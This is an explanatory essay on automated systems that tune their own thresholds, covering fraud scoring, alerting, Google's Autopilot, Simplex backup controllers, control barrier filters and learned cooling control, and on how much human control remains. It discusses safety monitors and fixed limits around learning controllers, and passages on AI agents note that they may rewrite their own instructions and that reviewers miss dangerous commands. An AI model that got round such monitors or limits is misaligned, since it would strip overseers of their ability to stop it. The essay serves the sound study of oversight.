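# Systems that set their own thresholds and policies, and the human control that remains

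## What a system does when it sets its own thresholds

A threshold is a number at which an automated system changes what it does. A bank's software blocks a payment when its fraud score reaches a certain value, a monitoring tool alerts an engineer when the load on a server gets too high, and a broker's system requires more collateral when the estimated loss on a portfolio grows too large. Traditionally a person, the configurer, chose these numbers and revised them from time to time. Many systems now revise them from data, with no person approving each change. Engineers build these self-tuning systems because conditions change faster than people can adjust the settings, but that speed also makes it hard to tell how much control people still have.

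### A threshold that a person sets

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 payments in a week, and 100 of them are fraudulent. A model gives each payment a score from 0 to 99, and the shop blocks every payment that scores at or above a cut-off. With invented but plausible figures, two cut-offs might perform like this:

| | Cut-off 80 | Cut-off 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks (fraud) | 60 | 85 |
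| False negatives (missed fraud) | 40 | 15 |
| False positives (blocks on honest payments) | 40 | 300 |
| Honest payments that go through | 9,860 | 9,600 |

A false positive is an alarm or block when nothing was wrong, and a false negative is a failure to catch a real problem. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 stops 25 more frauds but also blocks 260 more honest payments, a little over ten for each extra fraud stopped. Honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so blocking just 3% of the honest ones makes them 78% of all blocked payments. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no cut-off eliminates both errors, and the best one depends on what each error costs the shop.

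Some payment companies let the person who configures the system choose the threshold. Adyen's *How can I find the balance between conversion and fraud prevention?* describes a product in which the user adjusts the blocking threshold by hand after seeing an estimated block rate based on past payments. According to Stripe's *Fraud scores explained*, teams regularly adjust their thresholds based on fraud rates, wrongly declined payments and the effect on customers.

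### The same threshold in a loop

Software can take over that routine. It records what became of the payments it let through, estimates how each possible cut-off would have performed, moves the cut-off to the value that best fits the goal, and starts again with the next batch. Say the shop wants to miss no more than 20 frauds in 10,000 payments while blocking as few honest ones as possible. In the first week, at a cut-off of 80, the software counts 40 misses. It looks back over the scores, finds that a cut-off of 66 would have held the misses to 20, and moves there. The next week thieves change their methods, their payments score lower, and misses climb to 30, so the cut-off drops to 58. Nobody at the shop chose 66 or 58. They chose 20. (Real reports of fraud arrive late, which makes the estimating step much harder.)

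The payments company Stripe sells software that works out blocking thresholds for merchants. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* lists three settings a merchant can choose from: maximise protection, balance risk and revenue, or maximise revenue. An optional control tightens the thresholds when it detects a wave of fraud and returns them to the default when the wave passes. Merchants can still write their own rules and set a threshold for one of the controls. But the settings permanently replace the older default blocking rule, according to Stripe's *Radar risk settings*.

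A loop can also adjust something less visible than a cut-off. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in production at Amazon that combines scores from several risk models and keeps changing how much each model counts. When the truth about an order comes in, the update is

new weights = old weights + a × K × (z − y)

where z is 1 for a fraudulent order and 0 for an honest one, and y is the probability of fraud that the system had predicted. K sets the size of the step for each model and is larger where the weights are still uncertain; a controls how strongly the newest orders count. If a fraudulent order had a predicted probability of 0.2, the error is 0.8, and the models that had scored the order as risky gain weight. All this happens "without human intervention". Amazon's staff supply the costs of investigations and of mistakes, and they pick from a menu of precomputed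 trade-offs between the number of investigations and the fraud that each one catches.

### Value, policy, limits and objective

A person might set four different things in such a system. A threshold is a single value, such as the cut-off of 80. The policy is the full rule for how the system responds to what it observes, such as approving low scores, sending middling ones to a human reviewer and declining the rest. A fixed limit is a bound that the self-tuning part cannot alter. For example, Stripe's automatic settings do not override a merchant's own rules, so a rule against payments above a certain amount would hold whatever the threshold was. The objective is the quantity the system is built to maximise or minimise. The shop's ceiling of 20 missed frauds looks like a fixed limit but is part of the objective, because the loop only aims at it and exceeded it in the second week.

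Automation takes over different parts of this list in different fields. The table gives a typical division; individual products vary.

| System | Single values | Policy | Fixed limits | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud models | Software | Mostly software, which weighs the signals | People, through their own rules | People, as a trade-off between fraud and lost sales |
| IT monitoring | Software, from a baseline of normal behaviour | People choose what to watch and whom to alert | People, if they add a static alarm | People, as a sensitivity level |
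| Financial margin models | Software, from recent prices | People choose the formula | People, as minimum levels of collateral | People, as the share of losses to cover |
| Learned physical controllers | Software | Software, from trial and error | People, as safe ranges that a separate component enforces | People, as a reward |
| Pricing algorithms | Software | Often software | People, as lowest and highest prices | People, usually profit or revenue |
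| Language-model agents | Software | Software, which may rewrite its own instructions | People, as permissions | People set the task; software may fill in the rest |

Software sets the individual values in every row. People still set the objective almost everywhere, though often in very brief terms. For cloud service alerts, Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* tells users that they "don't have to know the 'right' threshold". They choose a sensitivity from a menu, such as low or medium, and one alert rule can then cover hundreds of separate measurements, each with its own moving bounds. Ben Porat (2025), in *Announcing public preview of dynamic thresholds for log search alerts*, extended the method from numerical metrics to the results of system log searches.

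### When the changes happen

Some systems recalibrate on a schedule, say every night. Others retrain only when they detect signs of concept drift, a change over time in the relation between what a model observes and what it predicts. With continuous learning, as at Amazon, every new case alters the model slightly. Recalibrating a cut-off leaves the scores unchanged, but retraining changes them, so a shop that keeps its cut-off at 80 after retraining may well block different payments than before.

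Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the three approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, with a cap on the number of retrainings and a delay before each new model took effect. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, a blind schedule beat both triggers. After a sudden drift in synthetic data, the schedule reached 70.3% accuracy, against 61.8% for a trigger that fired when recent errors passed 27%, and 61.4% for a statistical drift detector. The error trigger wasted most of its retrainings on noise before any drift had occurred. With identical settings, it used all five retrainings before the drift on two data streams and all five after it on another. Whoever set the error threshold could not have predicted which would happen.

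Continuous learning did better still. It reached about 77% on the synthetic data whatever the retraining rule, while a model retrained on a schedule and frozen in between averaged 66%. Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that correct answers arrive at once, which they do not in fraud detection, so the size of the gap may be different in practice. If continuous learning still does better there, the better method will also be harder to oversee, because a model that changes with every case never produces a new version that someone could inspect before it goes live, as scheduled retraining does.

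Software can even decide when to retrain a model. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) replaces the schedule or trigger with a learned policy that decides whether to update the model or wait. The paper reports that this policy got better results than fixed schedules, including one that retrained equally often.

### What counts as control

People control such a system to the extent that they can foresee the range of its behaviour, change or stop it in time, and account for it afterwards. They can foresee the range without predicting each value. A shop may not know whether next Tuesday's cut-off will be 58 or 66 but still know that it will stay between 50 and 90. How quickly people need to step in depends on how fast the damage builds. If a cut-off falls to 20 on the busiest shopping day of the year, a weekly report comes too late. To account for a blocked payment,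 someone has to be able to find out which threshold was in force and why it was set at that level.

These tests draw partly on a philosophical account that grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that it would have been different if those had been different. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

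Neither condition requires a person to be nearby when the system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being "in the loop" is enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on controls very little, and they allow that a person can keep control from a distance in space and time. Configurers, who are always at a distance, can therefore still have control. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a responsibility gap in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while commanders accept the responsibility and overestimate the weapon. The same split could arise between a payment company's engineers, who know how the threshold moves, and a merchant who bears the losses and has seen three options on a screen.

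The two conditions only partly match the three tests. Tracing covers most of what accounting for a system requires, and part of foresight. Tracking requires more than foresight, because a perfectly predictable system can respond to the wrong thing, as the wolf classifier did. Neither condition directly covers the ability to stop a system in time, which matters a good deal when a setting can change many times in an hour.

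### Why people cannot review every change

People can keep control by approving each new value, but this becomes impractical when values change too often. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied a large internet company with more than 200,000 alert rules, 59,607 of them in a single system. Their software, built on language models, proposed revisions to 1,174 rules, and the company's engineers accepted 375. Review made a large difference, since a self-tuning version would have applied all 1,174. But if the software changed every threshold in that one system every half hour, it would make about 2.9 million changes a day. Reviewing each change for ten seconds would take roughly a thousand people working eight-hour shifts.

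Meta had a milder form of the problem. At peak, its engineers and automation make several sets of configuration changes per second, according to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account by one of the company's engineers. Developers used to try a change on one machine and check whether its measurements got worse than its neighbours'. They could not keep up with the number of changes, so software now makes the comparison instead of developers. It does this before a change spreads and blocks the change if the measurements get worse.

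Hiring more reviewers would not restore much human control, because people become less attentive as they review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which people reviewed an AI coding agent's commands one at a time. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty prompts. The test involved commands rather than thresholds, and Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts. Thresholds may be harder to review, because a change from 66 to 65 looks harmless, and so would each of the next thirty one-point changes.

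When people review only the totals, they may see a harmful pattern only after the harm is done, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue about AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They propose moving much of the human effort to before the system acts, when people can write down the rules, the values and the conditions under which it must hand a case back to them.

There are four main views on what such advance work can achieve. The first is that people keep control by choosing the objective, because the thresholds are only a means to it. The second is that they keep control through fixed limits, which hold whatever values the system picks within them. The third is that they keep control by approving a change plan, a document that states before use which changes a system may make to itself and how they will be tested. The fourth, sceptical view is that people have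 control in name only once they delegate configuration, and remain answerable for settings that they can no longer foresee, correct in time or explain.

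## The view that people keep control by choosing the objective

The shop in the earlier example had a ceiling of 20 missed frauds and, for a week, a cut-off of 66. The shop cared about the ceiling, and the cut-off was only a means of meeting it. A model that scored on a different scale would have needed a different cut-off. People who think control lies in choosing the objective argue from cases like this that if a value follows from the goal and the data, whoever chose the goal has in effect chosen the value, and gives up nothing by letting software work it out.

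### From costs to a threshold

The argument is most exact when the goal takes the form of a cost for each kind of mistake. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule: in each case, take the action with the lower expected cost. Suppose that blocking an honest payment costs c_FP, missing a fraud costs c_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, then

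expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of approving = p × c_FN

Blocking is cheaper when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false block costs 5 and a missed fraud costs 95, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 95), or 0.05. When a payment has a 4% chance of being fraudulent, blocking it costs 4.80 on average and approving it costs 3.80, so the shop should approve it. At 6%, blocking costs 4.70 and approving costs 5.70, so the shop should block the payment even though it is 94% likely to be legitimate.

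The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 50 and 950 give the same threshold as costs of 5 and 95. Elkan shows that a table that also assigns values to correct decisions still gives a single threshold, as long as each mistake costs more than the right decision would have. Once the costs are set, there is no separate threshold to choose. A manager who states costs of 5 and 95 and then asks for a threshold of 0.20 is acting as if a missed fraud cost four times as much as a false block, rather than the nineteen times implied by the stated costs.

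The threshold on the probability can therefore stay the same while the cut-off on the score moves. Suppose a model learned from data in which 1% of payments were fraudulent, and a wave of fraud raises the share to 3%. If fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before, Elkan's formula for a changed base rate raises an estimate of 2% to about 5.9%. The shop should now block a payment it would have approved a week earlier, although nobody has changed a cost.

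Costs can also differ from one payment to the next. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent card payment gains $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The same algebra then gives a threshold for the probability of fraud of about 40% for a $10 purchase, 15% for a $100 purchase and just under 4% for a $1,000 purchase. Setting a threshold by hand for every amount would be impractical, but all of them can be calculated from a table with four entries. Software for this is easy to find. For example, the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how to tune a threshold from stated gains and costs, and cites Elkan's paper.

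### IBM's programme for self-managing computers

IBM had by then begun to apply the same idea to whole computer systems. In 2001 the company warned that software was becoming too complex for people to install, configure and tune. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) first described IBM's answer in full, which was to build systems that manage themselves "given high-level objectives from administrators". Autonomic computing is named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention.

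Kephart and Chess, both IBM researchers, described systems that would configure themselves, optimise their own performance, repair their faults and defend themselves against attacks. Each component would have its own managing software, which would monitor the component, analyse what it found, plan a change and carry it out. People would supply policies stating what they want but not how to achieve it. One argument for leaving the rest to the system was that people were already failing at it. A large database system could have hundreds of adjustable parameters, more with every release, and few people knew how to set them. Tuning one large subsystem could also disrupt the others.

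They expected the handover to happen in stages. Software would first collect information for administrators, then recommend actions, and then make lower-level decisions itself as people came to trust it. People would make fewer decisions, mostly about larger matters.

They also expected self-management to reduce human error in general but greatly magnify any error in specifying a goal. Such an error would be very difficult to trace to its source, because a goal affects the settings only indirectly. An attacker would also gain more by altering a goal than by altering a setting. They proposed simpler ways for people to express goals, and systems that check goals and reject implausible or dangerous ones. So even in the first full statement of the view, choosing the objective gave people control only if they chose it well, and they might find it hard to tell when they had not.

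The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* makes a similar case about government agencies. It argues that an agency can always disclose the basic terms of an algorithm's objective function, and that doing so meets the usual legal standards for giving reasons. But disclosing the objective accounts for only part of a decision. A shop could explain why it blocks payments above a 5% risk, but a customer whose payment was blocked would probably also ask why the software put the risk at 6%, which the objective doesn't explain.

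### How well people set thresholds by hand

The case for delegating the values is stronger if people set them badly. In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) analysed what users would need in order to adjust an alert threshold correctly. They pointed out that it is hard to work out the right setting, especially because people react strongly to false alarms, and hard to collect the information that the calculation requires. A merchant, for example, hears from angry customers on the day of a false block but may learn of a missed fraud weeks later. Meyer and Sheridan concluded that users often cannot identify the best setting and are unlikely to choose an adequate one.

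People set thresholds poorly even when they are given the relevant information. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students act as quality inspectors. The students set the threshold at which a simulated detector flagged products as faulty, and could change it after every ten products. They knew the share of faulty products, either 15% or 85%, and the points they would lose for each kind of mistake, either 50 or 120. When the two penalties were swapped, the students moved the threshold in the right direction but only about a quarter as far as they should have. Some students could also see how likely a flagged product was to be faulty at each threshold they tried. These students adjusted almost correctly for the share of faulty products but still gave too little weight to the penalties.

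This is good evidence for dividing the work, because Elkan's formula turns costs into a threshold without error. It is weaker evidence that people can supply the costs, since the experimenters had supplied them. Poor tuning also may not always do much harm. Botzer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lehto and colleagues in which people adjusted a threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, yet performed nearly as well as people whose threshold was set optimally by software. The cost curve is flat near the best threshold, so a small error there does little damage.

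Outside the laboratory, people often leave the default settings unchanged. In *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017) examined a month of records from five units of one hospital. By default, the monitors sounded an alarm when a patient's heart rate fell to 50 or rose to 130 beats per minute. Staff adjusted these limits for only 51% of the 337 patients who had heart-rate alarms. The first adjustment came after a median of 17.9 hours, although hospital policy called for a review at every change of nursing shift. Staff typically raised the upper limit by 5 beats or lowered the lower limit by 1, and alarms were no less frequent afterwards. In one case, a nurse lowered the lower limit from 50 to 48, and 41 more alarms sounded in the next 2.6 hours.

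### Google's Autopilot

The most direct comparison between hand-set and automatic values comes from Google's data centres, where every program has a memory limit. The system may shut down part of a program with an out-of-memory error if the limit is too low, and reserved memory sits idle if it is too high. The programs' engineers worried much more about shutdowns than about waste, so they asked for too much memory.

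Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe the software that took over these limits. Its machine-learning version considers every possible limit L and picks the one that minimises

w1 × overruns(L) + w2 × underruns(L) + w3 × change(L)

Overruns are recent measurements of memory use above L, and underruns are those below it. The last term is 1 if L differs from the present limit and 0 otherwise, which discourages frequent small changes. Older measurements count for less, and the software adds a safety margin to the result. It runs many variants of this calculation, which differ in their margins and in how quickly they discount older measurements, and for each program it uses the variant that would have cost least in the past. The weights w1 and w2 serve the same purpose as c_FN and c_FP in the fraud example. According to Rzadca and colleagues, they correspond roughly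 to the money lost through poor service and spent on machines.

The study compared 5,000 long-running programs in each of four groups. The system shuts down a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but shuts down a task that exceeds a soft limit only when the machine runs short of memory. The simpler version of Autopilot sets limits from statistics on recent use.

| | By hand, hard limit | By hand, soft limit | Autopilot, simple statistics | Autopilot, machine learning |
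|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of requested memory left unused | 60% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Out-of-memory failures per task per day | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Program-days with serious failures | 862 | 1,059 | 142 | 109 |

Both versions of Autopilot wasted less memory than people did and failed less often. The machine-learning version had more small failures than the simpler one because its designers accepted occasional failures, in programs that could tolerate them, in return for using less memory. On this view, people should keep deciding trade-offs like this one.

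A second comparison followed 500 programs whose owners switched to Autopilot in the same month. Average unused memory fell from 75% to 20%, and the number of program-days with any out-of-memory failure fell from 348 to 48. The drop in failures probably overstates Autopilot's effect, because nearly all of these programs moved from hard to soft limits at the same time, which could reduce failures by itself. The study was also observational. Owners of large, important programs had to agree to the switch, and some programs may have stayed under manual control because Autopilot handled them badly. Still, serious failures were about ten times as frequent even under hand-set soft limits as under Autopilot, and selection would have to be very strong to explain that difference.

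Google's engineers chose the weights in a way that fits the theory less neatly. They tried many combinations on recorded data instead of fixing the weights in advance and accepting the outcome. They manually examined the programs that fared worst and, if the results seemed unacceptable, gave those programs more influence in the next round. They exercised control as much by inspecting results as by stating a goal. The programs' owners had less control. They could set upper and lower bounds or declare how well a program tolerated failures, but Google chose the weights.

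By 2020, Autopilot managed programs that accounted for 48% of the resources in use across Google's machines, and later work has carried automation further. Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) report that software that predicts peak demand, letting Google promise more capacity than a machine has, raised usable processor capacity by 10–16% over making no such promises. *LAVA*, which places virtual machines according to how long they are likely to run, cut stranded processor capacity by about 3% and stranded memory by about 2% in production. Neither result compares the software with people setting the same values. Google Cloud now offers customers automatic adjustment of memory and processor settings, alongside manual control and a mode that only makes recommendations (*Scale container resource requests and limits*).

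Software now also chooses the settings of the scheduler that assigns programs to machines. Google regularly uses an optimiser for this, according to *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025). The optimiser's goal is a defined measure of productivity, the number of instructions carried out per unit of computing capacity used. Settings can be tested on a simulated copy of the data centre before anyone applies them.

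Results outside Autopilot are more mixed. *Optimal Configuration of API Resources in Cloud Native Computing* (2025) points out that common tools that add capacity when processor or memory use crosses a threshold still leave resources idle, because either measure can trigger an expansion of both. These tools also treat each service separately and miss dependencies between services. Much of Autopilot's advantage may therefore come from a well-built cost function and years of records, which many users of automatic scaling do not have.

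### What has to be true for the argument to work

The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 6% of the payments assigned a 6% risk turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose the model assigns a risk of 8% to a group of payments of which only 3% are fraudulent. With costs of 5 and 95, the software blocks them all at an average cost of 4.85 each, when approving them would have cost 2.85. The shop has stated its costs correctly and still gets the wrong decisions. Elkan warns that one common type of classifier gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases in the right order, and suggests finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability. Someone therefore has to keep checking scores against outcomes.

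People must also be able to state the costs. The loss from a missed fraud is fairly easy to look up, but the cost of annoying an honest customer is mostly a guess. If a false block really costs 15 and not 5, the correct threshold rises from 5% to almost 14%. Costs can also be recorded wrongly. Elkan criticises a widely used set of loan data that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. Both refusals have the same effect on the bank's cash, so the two entries should be equal. The error happens to leave the best threshold unchanged, at a one-in-six risk of default, but it distorts the totals that a manager would use to compare one month's lending with another's.

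Some systems estimate the costs as well as the probabilities. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001) summarises Elkan's work with Zadrozny on problems where both are unknown for a new case and software has to learn them. Learning the costs may well improve the decisions, but it weakens the claim that people keep control by stating the costs, because they then state only some of them.

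Finally, the software needs data on the results of its decisions. Autopilot was unusual in that, once it knew how much memory a program had used, it could calculate how well every other limit would have worked, except in the rare cases where the limit had been too low and the program had failed. Rzadca and colleagues say that this made their problem considerably easier. A shop that blocks a payment usually never learns whether it was fraudulent, and for the payments it approves, it finds out late, as Probabl's card fraud tutorial, *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, notes. Measurements can mislead even when they are plentiful. *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses simulations to study how faults in cloud infrastructure cause automatic scaling to allocate the wrong amount of resources.

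### Did anyone review the old values?

When one of these conditions fails, one might want a person to review the values directly. Defenders of the view reply that automation removes little actual review, because people rarely checked the values when they set them by hand. Across 10,000 programs with manual limits, Rzadca and colleagues counted 334 changes in a month, so at least 96% of the programs kept the same limit throughout, although the popular ones probably needed a new limit every two to four weeks. The intensive care records show a similar pattern.

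The reply is strong, but it relies on a count of changes, which leaves out the times when people reviewed a value and found nothing wrong with it. In the hospital, patients whose limits stayed the same had a median of 4 heart-rate alarms, compared with 64 for the other patients, so many of the unchanged limits may have needed no adjustment. A neglected value also has the advantage of being stable. An engineer who comes back after a year finds the same memory limit, whereas Autopilot changed limits a few hundred times as often as people did, even though it changed nothing on about 70% of program-days.

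Some engineers at Google were happy to let software set the values but wanted to write the policy themselves, not just choose the objective. Within three months of Google letting them replace Autopilot's standard calculation with their own, the replacements were managing 13% of the company's computing resources. Some teams had spent years refining their own scaling rules. Others knew of a better signal than past use. For instance, the load on Google's file servers rises almost linearly with the total size of the files they hold.

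## The view that people keep control by fixing limits the system cannot move

The owners of programs in Google's data centres could set the highest and lowest memory limits that Autopilot would use. On a second view of control, limits like these matter more than the system's objective. An engineer who fixes the maximum level of a tank does not have to state how much worse an overflow is than an idle pump, or know how likely either is. Any setting that keeps the tank below that level is acceptable, whoever or whatever chose it. People limit margin models in the same way with minimum levels of collateral, and language-model agents with code that the agents cannot rewrite. Control engineers have taken this idea furthest, because they can sometimes prove that a machine will stay within its limits.

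### A backup controller and a monitor

The Simplex architecture, introduced by Sha and colleagues, has three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network that keeps learning, normally runs the machine, although nobody has verified that it is safe. A backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. A monitor checks what the high-performance controller is about to do and switches to the backup before the machine can leave that set.

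Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. A rover with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 4 metres at 4 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Suppose a wall is 5 metres ahead and the monitor checks every half second. If the learned controller's command would hold the rover's speed, the rover would be 3 metres from the wall at the next check and would still need 4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore switches to the backup now, and the rover stops 1 metre short of the wall.

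The monitor stepped in before the rover had broken any limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the states that satisfy a limit now from the smaller set of states in which the machine can go on satisfying it. A car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit it yet, but can no longer brake in time. Engineers have to work out the smaller set, whose size depends on what the brakes can do.

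The monitor's check uses only the rover's speed, its distance from the wall and the proposed action. It does not depend on how the learned controller works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers do not have to repeat the proof when the controller changes. This matters for self-tuning systems, where a controller can retrain itself every night.

The unverified controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. A collision-avoidance system, which the Air Force had added to the jets less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

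A limit stays fixed only if the learning software cannot interfere with the monitor. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put the neural network in one virtual machine and the monitor, the backup, the sensors and the motors in another, on the same chip. A fault or cyber-attack in the first machine should leave the second unharmed. In tests on a rotating pendulum and a small rover, the backup prevented failures the neural network would have caused.

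In the traditional version of Simplex, the backup keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Phan and colleagues retrain the neural network while the backup runs the machine. They return control to the network when a simulation predicts that the backup won't need to take over again for some time, or when the machine is far enough from unsafe states.

### A filter that changes the action as little as possible

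Switching to a backup interrupts whatever the machine was doing. A runtime filter can instead replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, usually with the help of a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every other. The safe set is then

h(x) ≥ 0

and the filter allows only actions that satisfy

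dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. One can think of h as the remaining safety margin. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at the boundary, where h is zero, it may not shrink at all. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. Among the allowed actions, the filter picks the one closest to what the learner proposed.

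Suppose a tank has a maximum level of 10, so that h = 10 − level. Liquid only flows in, and the inflow rate u is the rise in level per minute, so dh/dt = −u. The condition becomes

u ≤ α × (10 − level)

At a level of 9, with α = 0.5, the inflow can be at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the learner outputs an inflow of 2, the filter reduces it to 0.5, but it would leave an inflow of 0.3 unchanged.

| Level | Safety margin h | Highest inflow with α = 0.5 | Highest inflow with α = 2 |
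|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a learner always selects an inflow of 2, the filter allows it up to level 6 when α is 0.5, and up to level 9 when α is 2. The larger value restricts the learner less but leaves less time to react. The guarantee assumes that the filter recalculates continuously, but real software does so at intervals. If the filter allows an inflow of 0.5 at level 9 and doesn't recalculate for three minutes, the tank reaches 10.5. To keep the level from exceeding 10, the filter has to recalculate at least every two minutes when α is 0.5, and at least every thirty seconds when α is 2. Even in this simple case, an engineer who has fixed the maximum level still has to choose α and how often the filter recalculates.

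### Cooling Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google gave software control of the cooling in several of its data centres in stages, much as Kephart and Chess had expected. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings, which the operators vetted and carried out. The operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found that following the recommendations took too much work. They asked whether they could have the energy savings without the manual steps, and by 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly.

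Every five minutes the software takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software discards the actions whose predicted effects are least certain and chooses those that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It checks the chosen actions against a list the operators wrote, and the data centre's local control system then checks them against its own constraints. The operators can turn off AI control at any time, and the older, hand-written rules then take over. If the AI breaks a constraint, the system automatically goes to a neutral state.

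The older rules serve the same purpose as a Simplex backup, although Google relied on long experience with them and repeated checks instead of the proof Simplex requires. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency compared with the period before AI control grew from 12% to about 30%. Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately kept the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

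### Writing down the limits for two buildings

A later trial shows how much work it takes to state the limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes software that controlled the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at two sites, in a trial run with the building-equipment company Trane. One site was a university campus, and the other combined a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The software used reinforcement learning, which means it learned from the results of its own actions which ones earned the most reward. In this trial, lower energy use earned more reward.

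For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's hand-written rules ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its own rules beforehand, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger.

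The researchers, Trane and the building managers agreed on 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. An action constraint might set the lowest water temperature that the software can request. The software could guarantee these, because every five minutes it drew up as many as 100,000 candidate actions that already satisfied them. An observation constraint applies to what happens afterwards, such as how warm the water in the pipes becomes, and the software could only predict that. It kept a candidate if

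predicted value + k × uncertainty ≤ limit

where the uncertainty is the disagreement among several neural networks and k sets how cautious to be. The limits on observations therefore held only as well as the predictions did. In practice, the learned controller broke them about as often as Trane's rules did, which was not very often. The software could not alter these limits, but since it could break them, they worked more like the shop's ceiling of 20 missed frauds than like a wall.

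For a time the networks' predictions hardly changed when the proposed action did, a fault that ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal. Trane's rules had repeated the same few actions for months, so a network trained on those records could predict well from the state of the plant alone. A filter relying on these predictions could not separate safe actions from dangerous ones. The team found the fault by testing the networks against relationships that cooling engineers knew to be true, and fixed it largely by restricting the information each network received.

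The limits also had to be revised. The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list all of them in advance, let alone in mathematical form. One temperature limit was a nested formula containing six other quantities, some of which were measurements and some values that a manager might change. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permissible action. At other times the team noticed that Trane's rules produced actions that the constraints barred the learned controller from taking, so the team relaxed the constraints.

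Learned control of cooling does not seem to have spread far since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats these two trials as its evidence for commercial buildings, and describes them as field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because the public record may also fit a controller that only predicts and optimises. But Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say that their algorithm was similar to the one in the data centres. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) mentions another system, from the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, that controls heating and cooling at TELUS sites across Canada. One reason for the slow spread may be that each building needs dozens of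 new constraints, since Luo and colleagues name the engineering work per site as an obstacle to wider use.

### The X-15 accident

Engineers built machines that adjusted their own settings within fixed limits long before neural networks ran cooling plants. One of these machines was an X-15, one of three rocket planes that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. It broke up in flight on 15 November 1967, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the first and only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

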